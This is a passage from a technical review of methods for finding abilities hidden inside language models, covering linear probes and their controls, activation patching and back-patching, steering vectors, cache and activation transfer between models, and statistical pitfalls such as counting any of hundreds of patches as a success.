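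An evaluator who has both measurements can distinguish three cases. If the output scores rank the items well, the model has the information, and a prompt or a new cut-off may be enough to extract it. If only the probe ranks them well, extracting the information requires access to the model's internals. If neither does, there is no sign that the model worked out the answer. Villuri and colleagues found this third case when Qwen3-0.6B had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, where the probe reached only 0.58 and the output scores 0.54.

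Changing the cut-off cannot fix every problem with output scores. When the 4-billion-parameter model was told to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its scores ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one version of the prompt, with an AUC of 0.03. The model had evidently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions well but matched them to the wrong letters.

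A badly placed cut-off can't explain the hidden factual knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues reported. Their measure ranks candidate answers to the same question, so a general lean towards "yes" raises all the candidates' scores together without changing their order. In one of their examples, Gemma had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, a probability of 76%, but the probe ranked Volvo Buses first. This knowledge was hard to use, however. Letting the probe choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer by hand wherever the model had never produced it raised accuracy to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the correct answer.

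Prompts can also close part of a readout gap in somewhat larger models. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested seven models of up to 31 billion parameters on mathematics problems that lacked essential information or contradicted themselves. Models often invent solutions to such problems. One probe predicted whether a problem had a solution, and another predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable in writing. For Gemma 4 31B, hinting in the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable changed only the second probe's prediction in 34.6% of cases and only the first probe's in 6.6%. The hint mostly affected what the model wrote, although part of this contrast could be noise because the first probe was less accurate.

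### Why a hidden state cannot hold more than the input

A fixed model turns an input X into a hidden state H by a fixed calculation. For any target T, such as the correct answer, it follows that

I(T; H) ≤ I(T; X)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data-processing inequality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used it to argue that the hidden states of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, as long as no two sentences produce the same states.

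By this standard, a hidden state that contains the answer is unremarkable, because the question already determines the answer. This is true even of a question about who wrote a book, although only someone familiar with the book could name the author.

Mutual information ignores how hard that step is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes it into account. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information in X about Y is then

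I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction error (in bits) that any member of V can reach when it has X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. Calculation can increase this quantity. An encrypted message fully determines the original text, but to a reader with limited computing power it becomes useful only after decryption.

A network can increase usable information without increasing mutual information. For example, let a and b be two fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The pair determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of a and b separates the two cases, and the best logistic regression gives each a probability of 1/2, so the usable information is 0. Now suppose one layer of a network also computes the product ab. Since a + b − 2ab equals Y, the usable information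 rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is still 1 bit. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), such a feature "can only make existing information more usable".

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum is enough to read the information from the hidden state. This matters because the model's next layer also starts by taking weighted sums of that state.

The inequality is also why later layers cannot recover a detail the vision encoder has lost. A token's state can still gain information from layer to layer, because attention brings it in from other tokens.

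### Whether the probe does the task itself

A flexible probe with enough training data could learn to solve the task itself, in which case its score would be weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word had a fixed but randomly chosen tag. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so the probe had to memorise them.

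A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's slightly better score on the real task may therefore reflect only its greater capacity to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents comparing the real and control tasks as the check on a probe's accuracy.

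Pimentel and colleagues argue against preferring simple probes. They say the best-performing probe, however complex, gives the closest estimate of how much information a state contains. That is right for mutual information, but an evaluator who wants to know why a model failed has a different goal, because the model's remaining layers may be unable to use information that only a powerful outside network can extract.

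Random labels are also a poor control for many capability evaluations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. The control works because the same words turn up again in the test set. If every test question is new, a probe with random labels scores at chance no matter how powerful it is. The controls have to fit the task instead:

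- Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic problems. The probe's AUC fell from 0.962 only to 0.817, so it had been relying heavily on how plausible the conclusions sounded. For invalid conclusions that merely swapped who did what, the same change lowered it from 0.915 to 0.592, which is better evidence that the model had used the premises.
- When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as the hidden states did or better.
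- *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), whose probes predict whether a patch will succeed, shuffled the labels among states from the same position in the text, because position alone is a good predictor.

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with pictures of coloured shapes joined by arrows. Early versions of their probe scored almost perfectly on some image patches by reading whatever colour was there, without identifying the shape they were asked about. The shortcut stopped working after the researchers added pictures without that shape and trained the probe to label it as missing.

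### Whether the model uses the information

Even a well-controlled probe shows only a correlation. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where one property of the sentences never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' hidden states. Hidden states can therefore contain information that is only a by-product and that later layers do not use.

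To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Yoshida and colleagues took the states where their probe beat chance, replaced them with an uninformative average, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of randomly chosen states. Near the end of Qwen3-VL-8B's vision encoder, replacing the probe-selected states lowered accuracy on the arrows' colours by 32.9 points more than replacing random ones, but made almost no difference to accuracy on their direction. However, the model had answered only 53.9% of the direction questions correctly to begin with, where guessing gives 50%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Erasing information can show that a model uses it only on tasks the model does well, so the method can't test for use in a readout gap, where the model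 by definition does badly.

Replacing a model's internal state with one from another run avoids this difficulty. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used probes to study models' answers about pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. When asked to count the legs, the models usually gave the familiar number for both. In 49.8% of these failures by a 3-billion-parameter model, and 62.5% by a 7-billion-parameter one, a probe on at least one middle layer gave the correct count a probability above one half. These probes were small neural networks, so Hewitt and Liang's caution applies to them.

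Zhou and colleagues then ran the smaller model on the ordinary pictures and replaced the last prompt token's state, one layer at a time, with the state from the edited picture. Replacements in the middle layers barely affected the answer, even though probes could often recover the correct count from those layers. The effect more than tripled in the attention step of layer 27. Even at the last layer, where the replacement reproduces the model's full response to the extra leg, the odds of the correct count relative to the familiar one rose on average by a factor of only about 1.35.

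### Finding where the answer gets lost

Most of these probes test for the answer itself, at or near the end of the prompt, after many layers of processing. When a probe succeeds and the model fails, the result shows a readout gap. It reveals little about the input route, because the information has already come in by that point. To test the input route, an evaluator has to probe for the facts the task depends on at the point where encoding ends, such as the output of the vision encoder or a number's own tokens in the early layers. If those facts are readable there when the task is given as text but not when it is given as a picture, the picture is probably causing the failure.

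Comparing probes for the facts, probes for the result and the model's output scores then suggests where a failed attempt broke down.

| Facts readable after encoding | Result readable later | Output scores rank answers well | Likely failure | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Encoding | Another format, or injecting the facts |
| Only in late layers | No, or only near the end | No | Encoding finishes too late | Back-patching |
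| Yes | No | No | Computation | Written reasoning, or back-patching |
| Yes | Yes | No | Readout | Changing the internals or fine-tuning |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Choice of output | Worked examples or a new cut-off |

The third row fits the sums of atomic numbers that Brauer and colleagues studied, where a probe could read both numbers but not their total. A "no" is always weaker evidence than a "yes", because the information may be spread over many positions or be in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

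Probing only the vision encoder can mislead, as Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams of nodes and arrows show. In the encoder, the colours and shapes of individual nodes became easier to read in deeper layers, but probes for the properties of the arrows stayed close to chance on every patch. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the encoder had failed to capture the arrows' direction. But in the language model, the direction became readable on the question tokens that named the two nodes. Later layers cannot create information about a picture, so the direction must have been in the encoder's output, probably spread over several patches. The model lost it between those tokens and the answer. For a harder property, whether a path of several arrows joined two nodes, probes scored only slightly above chance. Yoshida and colleagues counted any score above chance as a success, so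 that result is much less secure.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, placed probes at the encoding stage. Zhang blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and selected 83 examples where this hardly changed the output of Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes on the vision encoders of six models could tell the blurred pictures from the clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top answers changed only 2% to 11% of the time. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. But if an encoder registered nothing, a probe would still guess correctly half the time and the answers would never change, so the same subtraction would give 0.5. The probes also detected the blur, not the fact the question asked about. An encoder can register that an object has become blurry but lose the detail needed to answer, or the object may still be clear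 enough that the answer should stay the same.

Yuchi and colleagues' probes on the numbers themselves are more relevant to evaluating the input route. For numbers in scientific notation, size was easiest to read near the top of the network. The comparison with the other number also became readable only after many layers, leaving few layers to turn it into an answer. Among the seven models, those that encoded size better in their first three layers tended to answer better. This is the pattern in the table's second row, and it suggests that the same information might have helped had it been available earlier. Yuchi and colleagues could not test this because they did not change any hidden states as the models answered.

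## Injecting activations to bypass the input route

Yuchi and colleagues' probes suggest that a model would do better if information reached it earlier. To test this, a researcher has to put the information into an earlier layer and see whether the answer changes. The main experiments of this kind used small image generators and open models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, and none used a leading commercial model.

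### How to inject an activation

Patching involves a source run, which supplies a hidden state, and a target run, which receives it. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, give a general recipe:

h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

Here h(i, ℓ) is the state of token i after layer ℓ in the source run, and h*(i*, ℓ*) is the state it replaces in the target run. Before the replacement, f can adjust the source state, for instance to fit a different model, but it often leaves the state unchanged. The layers above ℓ* then run as usual to produce the model's answer.

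Researchers mostly use three versions:

- Patching takes the state from a run on a different prompt, as in the example of the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower.
- Back-patching uses the same prompt and the same token in both runs, with a target layer below the source layer.
- Adding a concept direction, or steering vector, v to the original state h gives h + αv, where the number α sets the strength.

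To back-patch the question "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, an evaluator would:

1. Run the question, check that the answer is wrong, and save the last token's state at every layer.
2. Run the question again, but overwrite that token's state at layer 8 with its saved state from layer 20.
3. Let the remaining layers run and record the new answer.
4. Try other pairs of layers on the development set, choose one pair, and test only that pair on the held-out items.
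5. Repeat the final test with states from unrelated questions, which should not help.

Overwriting a state with its own saved copy from the same layer is also a useful test. If the answer changes at all, the code has a bug.

Injecting at a low layer leaves the model more layers to process the information. But each layer learned to process the output of the layer below it, so a low layer may be unable to use a state taken from a much higher one. The layer where probes work best is also not necessarily the best one to inject into. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, measured where signs of toxic language were easiest to detect in a model with 8 billion parameters, then edited each type of component to reduce toxicity. Ease of detection was negatively correlated (−0.43) with the effect of editing. The outputs of the feed-forward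 steps showed the weakest signs of toxicity, but editing them reduced it most.

Replacing the activation of the wrong token can make the model's output incoherent. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that the first token of a prompt had a very large activation almost regardless of its content, and that replacing this activation ruined everything the model generated afterwards. Researchers often choose the last token of the prompt because the answer starts from its state. In a picture, the information may be spread over hundreds of tokens, so the researcher may have to replace all their activations at once.

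A patch can also be incomplete. A patch at layer 15 leaves the old token's states in place in the layers below, and if the model then writes several words, those words can still attend to these states. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this made some of their patches less effective.

When a researcher adds a vector instead of replacing a state, a weak addition changes nothing, and a strong one can push the state outside the range the model can handle. The best layer for the addition can also depend on its strength. When Pettyjohn and colleagues used a deliberately strong addition, the best place for it moved to a layer inside the network, so evaluators should tune strength and layer together.

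With so many ways to get the settings wrong, a failed injection is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

### An image generator that could draw more than its prompts produced

The clearest case of a gap comes from a toy diffusion model that Park and colleagues trained. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. This one took prompts that were short lists of numbers specifying colour and size. Its training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles. The set had no small blue circles, so the model could draw one only by combining what it had learned about size and colour.

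A separate classifier judged the colour and size of the circles the model drew. Early in training, a prompt for a small blue circle produced a circle closer to one of the three familiar kinds. In some of the five runs, ordinary prompts started to work after about 8,000 training steps, with almost 100% accuracy, but in the others they never worked.

Park and colleagues then went back to copies of the model saved during training and tried an internal edit. A small network called the embedding module turns the prompt's numbers into a vector h, which guides the drawing. They changed this vector to

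h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

where h_blue and h_large are the vector's components along the directions for "blue" and "large". They tried four values of α, from 0.1 to 4, and four of β, from 0.1 to 1. With this edit, the model drew small blue circles in every run from about 6,000 steps.

However, exaggerated prompts worked just as early. The normal prompt for blue had red, green and blue values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. When the researchers pushed these as far as 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95, small blue circles again appeared from about 6,000 steps in every run. The input-route gap between 6,000 and 8,000 steps is therefore very large if the evaluator allows only normal colour values, but close to zero if exaggerated values count as inputs.

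The two methods began to work at the same time, which is not very surprising, because the researchers had found the direction for "blue" by passing their most exaggerated blue through the embedding module. The internal edit was therefore partly an exaggerated prompt in another form. It is more informative that neither method worked much before 6,000 steps. If the edits alone had produced the circles, they should have worked on earlier copies too.

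To test the input route more directly, Park and colleagues transplanted the embedding module from the end of training into earlier copies of the model, leaving the drawing network unchanged. In some of the five runs, normal prompts then produced small blue circles at about the same point in training as the edits did. In those runs, the drawing network could evidently use the right vector long before the embedding module learned to produce it. In the other runs, the transplant did not help this early, so a slow embedding module cannot be the whole explanation. A transplant can only help if the finished module handles normal prompts well, and in some runs it never did.

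The researchers also trained a model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, leaving out women wearing hats. Internal edits began to make the model reliably generate women in hats after about 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts never did in two million. This gap lasted longer than the one with the circles, but the comparison did not include exaggerated prompts, so some unusual input might have closed it.

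In another experiment, exaggerating the prompt was enough to bring out the ability without internal edits. The researchers hid the word "red" in half of the training prompts for red triangles, which made it harder for the model to learn that triangles can have other colours. Exaggerated prompts for a blue triangle were 100% accurate after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary ones still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. An evaluator who compared only ordinary prompts with internal edits could have wrongly concluded that no input would bring out the ability.

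### Repairing two-hop questions

Language models allow a less artificial test. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked in *Hopping Too Late* why models fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" when they know that John Lennon performed it and that he was married to Yoko Ono.

The researchers first traced where the two names appear inside the model. To find out what a hidden state contained, they patched it into a second prompt, which listed a few names with short descriptions and ended with the letter x. The patched state replaced the x's own, and the model continued the list. If it wrote "John Lennon", they concluded that the state encoded him.

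In two families of open models, Llama (2 and 3) and Pythia, the computation tended to follow the same order. John Lennon first became decodable at the token "Imagine", in the early layers. In the middle layers, information about him moved to the last token of the question, where Yoko Ono became decodable in the upper layers. To test the middle step, the researchers blocked the last token from attending to "Imagine" across seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They could decode the intermediate name at the song title in only 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly.

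This sequence fits the idea that a model can compute the first answer at too late a layer to look up the second. Back-patching copies the later state into earlier layers, which gives the model another chance to do the second lookup.

To test this, Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To exclude shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the words "the performer of". Of the remaining questions that the model got wrong, they kept only those where it answered both single-hop questions correctly, and took at most 50 for each type of intermediate entity. That left a few hundred failures per model. The table shows how many of these failures were repaired by at least one back-patch, either at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine") or at the last token of the question.

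| Model | Failures tested | Repaired at "Imagine" (%) | Repaired at last token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66.3 | 56.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63.2 | 61.8 |

A failure counted as repaired if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. This rule is generous, because a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. The percentages are therefore upper limits on what this method could achieve with one fixed pair. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers, but under the same rule this shows only that at least one patch left each correct answer intact. A fixed patch might still make some correct answers wrong.

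The locations of the successful patches fit the explanation fairly well. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the last token succeeded most often when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones. Patches into the highest layers at the song title never succeeded, presumably because too few layers remained to finish the computation. However, a back-patch also gives the model extra layers of computation, which could help even if the first name had not arrived too late.

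Biran and colleagues expect chain-of-thought prompting to be far more effective for answering such questions than back-patching, which they do not propose as a practical method. The gap may well be zero or negative, then, if the evaluator lets the model reason in writing.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had tried a related fix on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama. One question was about the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. They split the question in two and processed each part separately. They took the hidden state from the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script", which should encode Microsoft, and patched it in at the end of "The current CEO of". The model could then look up Microsoft's CEO without handling both steps in one pass.

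The test required questions whose two parts the model could answer separately, and only 46 of 1,104 candidates qualified. The model answered 19.6% of these correctly without help and 50% with a patch. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question gave 35.7%.

That comparison favours the patch in several ways. All methods had only 20 tokens to produce the answer, which left little room for written steps. The patch again counted as successful if any pair of layers worked. The step-by-step score of 35.7% may also cover fewer than 46 questions, since no whole number of correct answers out of 46 gives that percentage, but 15 out of 42 does. Most importantly, the researchers knew where each question divided, so the patched model did not have to notice that the question had two parts or work out which to answer first. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and present the result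 as a proof of concept.

### Late answers or weak ones

If the model fails because it finds the first answer, the intermediate name, too late, that name should appear in later layers in failures than in correct cases. In the data from Biran and colleagues, this was true of four of the six models. The difference was clearest in Llama 3 8B, where the name first became decodable at layer 8.9 on average in correct cases and 11.9 in failures, and it was almost zero in Llama 2 7B. In the other two models, Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the name appeared slightly earlier in failures. Lateness can therefore explain some of the failures but probably not all.

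Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, propose a different account. They tested two small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became decodable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average. The first intermediate name became decodable later, at layer 5.6 on average, at the token for the question's subject. This makes it very unlikely that the model worked through the hops strictly in order.

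In this account, the early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers to later hops, and attention in the deeper layers picks out the relevant one. A model fails when the early layers recall the later facts too weakly or the deeper layers do not pick out the answer strongly enough. When a model could recall each fact on its own but failed the combined question, the answers to later hops were indeed harder to decode from the early layers.

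Liu and colleagues did not find the reversed order on two-hop questions, so it does not directly challenge the two-hop results. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name appeared at layer 4.6 and the final answer at layer 10.1. But their explanation of the failures also applies to two-hop questions. It too predicts that back-patching would help, because a later state could strengthen recall in the early layers. A successful back-patch therefore does not show whether the answer was late or weak.

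To separate the two explanations, a researcher could strengthen the signal for John Lennon without moving it to an earlier layer. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that comes close to this. They took the difference between the hidden states for explicit and implicit versions of the question and added it to the model's state at a chosen layer. This multiplied the probability of the correct answer by 6.6 in an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.1 in a 70-billion-parameter model.

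Those figures fit the idea that recall was too weak, but they are ratios of probabilities, and raising a probability from 1% to 6.6% would rarely change the model's answer. Some of the increase may not involve a second lookup. At the strong setting, adding the vector at the final layer produced 66% of the largest possible gain in the 70-billion-parameter model and 34% in the smaller one. Almost no computation remains after that layer, so the vector was probably pushing the output directly towards related words.

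### Moving image information to earlier layers

For images, the back-patching experiment by Nikankin and colleagues is the closest match to an input-route gap. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B five tasks, each in a version with the data as text and a version with it as an image. The tasks were counting objects, doing arithmetic, naming an object's colour given its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral.

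The researchers first identified the attention heads and neurons that mattered most for the picture version and for the text version. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of these components. But when the researchers exchanged the components that processed the question, or those that generated the answer, between the two versions, the model still kept most of its performance. When they exchanged the components that processed the picture or the text data, the result was no better than with random components. This suggests that the models use similar machinery to answer both versions, and that the main difference is in how they process the data.

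They recorded the states of all image tokens in a later layer, or in a block of three or five layers, and copied them to earlier layers in a second run. They chose the best-scoring layers for each model and task. In Gemma, for instance, the best patch for counting copied states from around layer 36 to around layer 5. Average accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points, closing about 32% of the gap to text. The table shows three of the five tasks.

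| Model | Task | Image accuracy (%) | Gain from back-patching (points) | Text accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Colour by position | 74.2 | 0.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Factual recall | 68.1 | 0.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Mood of a scene | 92.6 | 2.1 | 97.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | Colour by position | 80.6 | 4.0 | 77.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | Factual recall | 45.0 | 2.4 | 83.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mood of a scene | 69.7 | 17.8 | 98.3 |
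| Gemma-3-12B | Colour by position | 46.0 | 1.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual recall | 66.5 | 1.8 | 80.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Mood of a scene | 92.6 | 5.5 | 98.7 |

Pixtral's 17.8-point gain raises the average considerably, and the mean gain over the other 14 combinations of model and task is about 3.7 points. In eight of the nine rows, typed text still beat the back-patched picture, so those rows have a positive input-route gap only if the information has to arrive as a picture.

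Back-patching also raised accuracy outside these purpose-built tasks. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose by 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma. Repeating the patch within the same run lowered accuracy after the first round for all but one combination of model and task. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to the states moving further from those the layers had learned to process.

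Because back-patching also adds computation, the researchers ran a control by back-patching the text versions in the same way. If extra computation were the whole explanation, text should have gained as much as pictures. It gained less in about 79% of cases. However, the models had less room to improve on text. Qwen2-VL already solved 99.2% of the typed arithmetic problems, so it could have gained at most 0.8 points. The control supports the idea that the content of the later states matters, but the evidence would be stronger if the text tasks had been as hard for the models as the picture tasks.

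Nikankin and colleagues think back-patching helps because image states come to resemble text states only in later layers. Shanbhag and colleagues reported evidence in November 2026 that seems to conflict with this. In PaliGemma-3B, even before the first layer of the language model, the states most similar to a given image patch came from visually related parts of the picture. When the researchers copied image states from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17, the model's output probabilities barely changed, with an average divergence of 0.20, where zero means no change. When they did the same with text states, the divergence was 34.23. They conclude that image states are usable from the start and hardly change, but that the model does not use them until later layers.

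The comparison with text is weaker evidence than it appears. The text tokens included the one that produces the answer, and overwriting its late state with an early one erases nearly all the model's processing of the question. PaliGemma also paid little attention to image tokens in any layer, so replacing their states might have had little effect whatever they contained. The study was also small, with between 100 and 200 pictures, and tested only whether the model could say how many objects a picture showed.

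The two accounts may also be compatible. Shanbhag and colleagues replaced a few image tokens with the most similar text tokens and found that the model paid more attention to those positions, including in the early layers. Back-patched image states look more like text, so perhaps they help because the model attends to them earlier, even if the original states already contained the information. One could test this by leaving the image states unchanged and increasing the attention from the question's tokens to them in the early layers. If that worked as well as back-patching, the problem would be that the model attends to the image too late, not that it encodes the image badly.

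### Sending activations from one model to another

Language models that work together normally exchange text, which is slow to generate and can leave out much of what the sender's hidden states contain, so some engineers inject one model's activations into another instead. If the receiving model did better with those activations than with any text, that would be further evidence of a gap between what a model can compute internally and what it can do from its inputs.

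Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, tested this with two copies of the same model. In one game, model A read a sentence stating that a person was at a certain landmark, and model B had to say which country the person was in. They ran B partway through its layers, replaced its last token's state with A's, and let B finish. They also tried adding or averaging the two states, but replacement worked best. They suspect adding does worse because it roughly doubles the state's size, which gives B a vector unlike those it normally handles.

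Across several tasks, activation messages beat text messages by up to 27%, with less than a quarter of the computation. In the games, they also beat the text messages A wrote, but the best input was a single prompt containing everything A and B knew. Activation messages almost matched the score with that prompt, so the input-route gap was about zero.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with the same pattern. Before connecting two models, the researchers tested whether a single model would benefit from a richer key-value cache, the stored vectors through which later tokens attend to earlier ones at each layer. The model read some worked examples followed by a question, and the researchers then deleted the examples' part of the cache. This left the question's entries, which already reflected the examples. Accuracy rose to 62.3%, from 58.4% without examples.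 Leaving the examples in the prompt was still about a point better, at 63.4%. Enriching only some layers worked slightly better than enriching all of them, but enriching the least suitable layers lowered accuracy.

Fu and colleagues then trained a small network to merge one model's cache into another's:

merged cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

Training changed only F and a switch for each layer that can block the sender's contribution, while both language models stayed fixed. The merged cache beat text messages by about 3.1% to 5.4% on average and was 2.5 times as fast. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the caches of two Qwen3 models without any training. The combination can outperform either model alone. However, the method requires caches of the same dimensions, and the tests covered only models that split text into tokens in the same way.

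These gains are weak evidence of the receiver's latent competence. The sender may contain facts that the receiver lacks, or may already have worked out the answer, and the cache can transmit either. The network F could also learn something about the tasks from its 500,000 training examples. When the two models are copies of each other, as in the games, at least all the knowledge comes from the same model, but the sender may still have done most of the computation.

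Transfer between different models is also unreliable. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a network to translate hidden states between small open models and tested it on 20 new questions. For three pairs of models, the translated state was closest to the receiving model's own state for the correct question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. He then injected the translated states while the receiving model was generating text and checked whether the text matched the right question. As a control, he injected the state for a different question.

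With Qwen2-0.5B as the sender and Phi-3-mini as the receiver, the text matched in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none in the control. With Mistral-7B as the receiver, the text never matched for either sender, even though the translated states looked just as accurate. A vector can therefore seem to contain the right information and still have no useful effect on the receiving model.

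## Telling an ability that was revealed from one that was supplied

A successful injection can mislead an evaluator as badly as a failed one, because the model may have reached the right answer by luck or the experimenter may have put part of the solution into the vector. The evaluator can't distinguish these cases from a real latent ability by accuracy alone, so controls are needed. Most of the evidence on such controls comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

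### Many tries

A model with 32 layers allows 496 back-patches for any one token. Suppose that each patch has a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one patch succeeds is then

1 − 0.999^496 ≈ 0.39

Biran and colleagues counted a failure on a two-hop question as repaired if any patch worked. Under that rule, a researcher would report repairing 39% of failures with a method that did nothing useful. This figure assumes, for illustration, that patches succeed independently of one another. Patches between neighbouring layers tend to give similar answers, which lowers the figure. The true chance that a patch succeeds by luck is also unknown, and it is probably higher for questions with few plausible answers.

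Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) measured this effect in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They let Llama 3.1 8B reason step by step on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and saved the hidden states of every token it wrote. They then told the model to give only the final number, and replaced the state of the last prompt token with one of the saved states from the same layer. They tried every written token at about half the layers, or roughly 2,700 replacements for a 170-token chain of thought.

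The model answered 8.7% of the questions correctly when told to answer directly and 84.6% when it reasoned in writing. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one patch produced the right answer.

Some patched runs produced mostly noise, such as repeated tokens or strings of symbols. The scoring took the last number in the output as the answer, so a stray number could count as correct. Only 3% of these noisy runs counted as correct, but 29.2% of the questions had at least one such success. Among runs that gave a bare answer, 10.8% were correct, and 92.7% of the questions had at least one success. In one published example, a patch made the model answer "12" to a question about the cost of birthday candles. The correct cost is $12, but the question also mentions a son who is 12.

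Brain researchers know the same mistake well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, so it found places in the brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. One correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 496 patches, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0001.

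It is simpler to choose one patch on the development set and keep it fixed, as with a prompt. Mehrafarin and colleagues came close to this by searching for the single location in the chain of thought, defined by relative position and layer, that repaired the most questions. When the model could write long outputs, the best location produced the right answer on 71% to 80% of the questions, depending on the length limit. They appear to have chosen the location on the same questions, but with 1,319 questions this should add only a few points, too few for luck to explain the result. But the model reached 84.6% by reasoning in writing, so if the evaluator allows written reasoning, the input-route gap for this fixed patch is negative.

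### Extra computation

If a researcher copies a state from layer 20 into layer 8 of a 32-layer model, layers 9 to 20 process the same information twice, so it passes through 44 layers before the model answers. A successful back-patch therefore shows that the model's weights can do the task with 44 layers of processing, but it is weak evidence about whether 32 would be enough.

The ability is still the model's own, but the evaluator should compare the back-patch with ordinary inputs that also give the model more computation, such as filler, a repeated question or written reasoning. It also helps to check whether the extra layers are enough by themselves, by back-patching a token unrelated to the needed fact, which adds just as many layers. If that corrects as many answers, the improvement did not depend on the content of the state. Nikankin and colleagues ran a related control when they back-patched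 text as well as images.

A state taken from a chain of thought can also contain results the model has already computed. One GSM8K problem concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three. Once the model has written "16 − 3 = 13", the states of all later tokens can incorporate that result. If a researcher moves one of these states into a run that has to answer at once, that run gets the result without doing the subtraction itself.

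The results show signs of this. When a patched run gave a bare answer, the answer was correct 9.1% of the time if the state came from the first quarter of the reasoning and 15.3% of the time if it came from the last quarter. One group of number tokens was unusually successful in Llama, and Mehrafarin and colleagues attribute this to how often those tokens appeared with the final answer.

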